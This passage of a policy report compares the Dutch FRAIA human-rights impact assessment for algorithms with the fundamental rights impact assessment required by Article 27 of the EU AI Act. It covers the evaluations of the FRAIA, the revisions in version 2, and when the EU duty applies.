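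No Dutch law required the organisations behind the ten forms to do a FRAIA, and most of the forms were still poor, so keeping the tool voluntary does not prevent superficial answers. The law often does require a DPIA, and the privacy assessments were much better. There were only six of these, they came from volunteers, and not all were DPIAs, so they cannot show that a legal duty improves quality. But they suggest that a duty does not have to turn an assessment into a formality if organisations also have expertise and guidance.

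### A short preliminary scan

Both evaluations recommend a quick test to decide whether an algorithm needs a full FRAIA. All the pilot participants saw a need for such a test. The FRAIAs in the second evaluation took from a week to a year and a half, and most interviewees said their organisation had no clear criterion for when to start one.

Rotterdam already has such a scan. In the Government of the Netherlands interview, Straatman said the municipality uses it for every algorithm it has or plans to develop, and that someone must sign off on the results of a FRAIA and answer for them. She said the FRAIA remained a one-off exercise in many other organisations.

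A scan has to establish quickly whether an algorithm affects fundamental rights, which is partly what the FRAIA exists to investigate. One pilot organisation proposed doing Part 4 first and skipping the rest if it found no effect. Straatman and colleagues rejected this because Part 4 depends on the answers to the earlier parts. A scan also relies on the judgement of staff, and the second evaluation found that they often struggle to identify the rights at stake. If they miss a risk in the scan, the organisation won't do the full FRAIA, where a colleague might have noticed it.

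Blijden and colleagues write that some algorithms might not need a FRAIA, such as simple decision rules laid down in law whose effect on fundamental rights the legislature has already considered in detail. They also want the scan to indicate when to do a FRAIA. Organisations that assessed an algorithm already in use described the work as overdue maintenance, and had trouble with Part 1 because the people in the session had not helped build the algorithm.

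The reviewers found in early 2026 that organisations were holding well-run sessions in person, as the first evaluation had advised, but that the recommendation for a scan had not had enough follow-up. Version 2 came out after they had finished their draft. Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) presents it as a better reflection of practical experience. In its June 2026 plans, Ministerie van BZK mentioned an existing scan for the DPIA but none for the FRAIA. The government sent the review to the House in July. In the covering letter, Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), it acknowledged that the depth of assessments varied greatly and called the findings very valuable, but did not promise a scan.

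## Article 27 of the AI Act and the revised FRAIA

From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require public bodies that use high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The FRIA covers fewer algorithms than the FRAIA, and a deployer (the organisation that uses the system) can complete it without arguing that the system is necessary or proportionate. Version 2 of the FRAIA includes everything that Article 27 lists, but to comply, deployers must also fill in an EU template and notify a supervisor.

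### How the duty entered the AI Act

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not require a FRIA. It placed most duties on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market. Deployers would mainly have had to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and use the provider's information for a DPIA if data protection law required one.

The European Parliament added the FRIA as Article 29a in June 2023. Its version applied to almost all deployers of high-risk systems, including private companies. They had to check that their use of the system complied with fundamental rights law and write a detailed plan for reducing any harm. A deployer that could not produce such a plan had to refrain from using the system. Deployers other than small and medium-sized companies also had to seek input from representatives of the people affected.

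The final text of 2024 is much weaker. Article 27 contains no duty to refrain from using a system, and a recital only suggests involving affected groups where appropriate. The article also covers fewer organisations. The version Muis quoted in her 2024 slides, still numbered 29a, no longer applied to private companies in general.

Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It covers the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and decisions about public benefits, but not critical infrastructure. The assessment has six elements:

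- (a) the processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose
- (b) how long and how often the deployer intends to use it
- (c) the categories of people and groups it is likely to affect
- (d) the specific risks of harm to them
- (e) the arrangements for human oversight
- (f) what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints procedures

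A deployer has to do the FRIA before first using the system and update it if any of the elements change. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but does not have to wait for approval. If a DPIA already meets some of the requirements, the FRIA complements it, so the deployer should not need to repeat that work.

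### Whether the FRAIA influenced Article 27

The FRAIA came out in July 2021, three months after the Commission's proposal and almost two years before Parliament added the FRIA. It could therefore have influenced Parliament, but not the original proposal.

*Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI* (2022), by the civil society group European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, is indirect evidence that the FRAIA influenced the AI Act. It appeared a week after the House of Representatives adopted its motion for a compulsory FRAIA. It welcomed the motion and called on the Dutch government and other member states to put a mandatory assessment for all AI systems into the AI Act. An amendment that cites the FRAIA, or a negotiator's statement that it served as a model, would be stronger, direct evidence.

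This is good evidence that campaigners used the Dutch example while the Act was under negotiation, but not that any legislator listened to them. ECNL also cited its own earlier recommendations on the subject, so the motion gave it a new argument for something it already wanted. It wanted much more than Article 27 provides, including assessments regardless of risk and findings that are always public.

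Muis's slides are even weaker evidence. She put the FRAIA next to the text of Article 29a and listed Norway, Finland, Austria and Italy as other countries that use the tool, but did not claim that it had influenced the Act. As a co-author of the FRAIA, she had an obvious reason to mention any influence she knew of, though one can't infer much from what a few slides leave out.

The resemblance between the two assessments is the weakest evidence that the FRAIA influenced Article 27. Version 2 can't show influence because it was adapted to the article. Version 1 shares several subjects with the article, such as the system's purpose, its effects on citizens and the role of staff, but anyone designing such an assessment would probably include those, and a DPIA already covers purposes, risks and safeguards. Article 27 lacks version 1's more distinctive steps, which are rating how serious the interference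 is, looking for a milder alternative, and weighing the algorithm's aim against the harm.

The Dutch motion plausibly made a FRIA easier to argue for in Brussels. But this evidence gives little support to the stronger claim that the FRAIA shaped the content of Article 27, because the article omits the core of the Dutch test.

### The two assessments compared

| | FRAIA (version 2) | FRIA (Article 27) |
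|---|---|---|
| Algorithms covered | High-risk AI and other algorithms with a substantial impact, including simple rules | High-risk AI systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Who has to do it | No one by law; the Interior Ministry recommends it to public bodies | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems |
| Necessity and proportionality | The team must argue both, unless specific legislation or case law settles the matter | Not among the six elements |
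| Notification | None | Results go to the market surveillance authority |
| Publication | Voluntary, though the ministry encourages it | Not required by Article 27, but under a separate provision public bodies enter a summary in an EU database |

The hypothetical municipality, which uses a supplier's risk scores to choose which benefit recipients to inspect, would probably have to do a FRIA because Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The supplier might object that choosing whom to visit is not yet a decision about benefits.

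For the FRIA, the municipality would describe the inspections and how often it runs the model. It would name people born abroad as a group at risk of discrimination, and could report that they received far more than their share of the visits in the trial. It would also explain how inspectors can overrule a score and how recipients can complain. Once it sent this to the authority, it would have met Article 27. Equal treatment law might still forbid the model, but the six elements would not require the municipality to compare it with random selection or with a version that leaves out the language course.

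The FRAIA does require the team to decide whether finding more wrong payments than under random selection justifies visiting more people born abroad. The team could decide that it does without telling anyone outside the municipality.

If the municipality replaced the model with five hand-written rules, Article 27 would probably not apply, since the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover rules written solely by people. The municipality could still do a FRAIA.

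### What changed in version 2

Version 2 has 68 questions, up from 57 in version 1, although Gerards and colleagues describe it as streamlined on the basis of user feedback. Part 2, on data and technology, shrank from 23 questions to 18, and most teams can skip three or four of those, depending on whether their algorithm is self-learning. Part 3 grew from 19 to 25, and Part 4, the fundamental rights test, from seven to 16, although teams using version 1 had to repeat six of the seven for each right.

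Much of the streamlining in Part 4 comes from letting teams stop early. A lawyer first checks whether legislation or court rulings already determine if the interference is justified. The team answers the last nine questions, on seriousness, effectiveness and necessity, only if the law gives no satisfactory answer. This should save time on well-regulated subjects, but it makes the result depend heavily on the lawyer. Gerards and colleagues call the lawyer indispensable for Part 4, but most of the organisations in the second evaluation had no human rights lawyer.

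The rating of seriousness is also more structured. In version 1, the team chose a colour. The team now discusses how important the affected aspect of the right is, then how far the algorithm restricts it, and combines the two answers into a rating of "serious", "medium" or "light".

*Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), a guide that accompanies the form, illustrates the scale with two privacy examples. Using data about people's sexual behaviour to decide who may give blood is a serious interference, which needs weighty reasons and careful research into alternatives. An app that uses anonymous data to suggest quieter cycling routes is a light interference, because cyclists can easily ignore it. Unequal treatment on a protected ground such as race is almost always serious, even if indirect. The invented municipality would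 therefore have little room to choose a milder rating.

Version 2 has two explicit stopping points in Part 4. The team has to start again if the algorithm is not effective enough to justify the interference, or not necessary enough. The final balancing has moved to a new Part 5, where the team lists the interests on each side, writes its advice and records any remaining risks. The responsible official or politician must then consciously accept or reject those risks. This gives the completed form a definite reader and use, which some organisations in the second evaluation had not decided on.

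Several other changes match what the pilot participants and facilitators had asked for. The list of roles is down from 16 to nine. Gerards and colleagues recommend a team of four to seven people who meet in person, with a discussion leader. According to the guide, the leader should have no stake in the algorithm, and at least two team members should understand the technology well enough to question it.

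The guide also explains bias in more detail. Many teams had given confused answers about it. For example, an organisation that uses gaps in employment to predict incapacity for work might give higher scores to women who had taken leave to have children. Similarly, an online survey would mostly represent people who are comfortable using the internet.

Participants had complained about duplicating the DPIA, and the revised FRAIA improves this only modestly. If the team finds in Part 4 that it needs a DPIA, it interrupts the FRAIA, does the DPIA using the answers it already has, and copies the main results back into the FRAIA. The organisation still ends up with two documents, and a separate handout explains how they fit together.

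The suggested timetable is optimistic. The form's example has two two-hour sessions and a final one-hour session, plus the lawyer's research in between. The standard pilot also lasted five hours, which some participants found too short even though the form used then had fewer questions. The guide suggests six hours in total.

Version 2 also has some inconsistent cross-references. Its instructions list section 4.6 among the most important in Part 4, but Part 4 ends at section 4.5. In Part 3, the question about harm refers teams to their list of positively affected public values, and the question about benefits refers them to the negatively affected ones.

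Generative AI, such as chatbots, is harder to assess. Gerards and colleagues acknowledge that public bodies usually buy these models from outside suppliers and cannot find out what data went into them or what biases they have. A chatbot can also serve many purposes, which makes it difficult to judge whether it is effective or necessary. The guide advises teams to assess specific uses, focus on bias in the output, and consider how to prevent staff from using the model for anything else.

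### Whether version 2 is enough for Article 27

The consultancy Dialogic developed version 2 with Utrecht University. Dialogic's *Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA)* (2026) presents it as a tool that "can be used to fulfil the obligations" on fundamental rights in the AI Act. Gerards and colleagues are more careful in the guide, writing that they built the requirements of Article 27 into the form and that no official template existed at the time.

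The claim holds up well on content. An icon marks the questions that correspond to Article 27, and the guide explains the connection. The questions on the algorithm's purpose and the surrounding process cover element (a), and those on period and frequency cover (b). Two questions about the effects on people cover (c) and (d). For the second question, the team should describe actual harm, such as financial loss or dismissal, and who would suffer it. The questions on the role of staff, monitoring and complaints cover (e) and (f).

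The six elements that Article 27 requires are all in Parts 1 and 3. A team that cared only about legal compliance could therefore skip the necessity test in Part 4. Organisations already found this test the hardest part of version 1, and Article 27 gives them no new reason to do it better.

The claim is weaker on procedure. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, deployers "will need to use" the template once it is final, and then notify the authority. Version 2 came out nine months before the draft template and has no notification step. A public body could use the FRAIA to work out its answers, but it would have to transfer them to the template. If the final template has more detailed questions than Article 27, the body would have to answer those separately.

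The European Commission's AI Office, which developed the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, is accepting comments on the draft until 15 January 2027. It also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test the draft on one of their own systems. The Commission plans to turn the final version into an online tool.

Deployers may fill in an easy online form without much thought. In an advisory letter of 2 April 2026, a temporary parliamentary committee on fundamental rights, the Tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en Constitutionele toetsing (2026), cited research by the EU agency which found that providers and users do not really know how to assess or limit risks to fundamental rights. A template can list the topics to write about, but they may still need something like the FRAIA's discussion to find out what the risks are.

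### When the duty applies

State Secretary Van Marum's letter of December 2025 gave August 2026 as the starting date, which was correct under the law at the time. A month earlier, the Commission had proposed a delay in the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify the AI Act. The Tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en Constitutionele toetsing explains that technical standards were not ready and some countries had not yet appointed supervisors. The Commission wanted the starting date to depend on when the standards became available, but in March 2026 the member states agreed on fixed dates. The Dutch government would have preferred a shorter delay but could not get enough support. The committee pointed out that the delay also postpones effective protection for citizens.

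The omnibus appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July as the date the regulation entered into force, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 27 is in section 3, and the European Commission gives the same date for the FRIA.

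Public bodies may have longer to comply for systems they already use. Before the omnibus was final, the committee explained that high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, but that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. On that reading, if the supplier put the municipality's model on the market in November 2027, the municipality could have almost three years to comply.

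Gerards and colleagues write that organisations do not need to revise FRAIAs they completed with version 1, but do not give a reason. One possible reason is that no Dutch law requires a FRAIA, so a new version cannot make an old assessment invalid. Article 27 will still require an organisation with a version 1 form for a high-risk system to complete the EU template when its deadline arrives. If its old answers are only a few keywords, as many were in the second evaluation, it will be able to reuse little of them.
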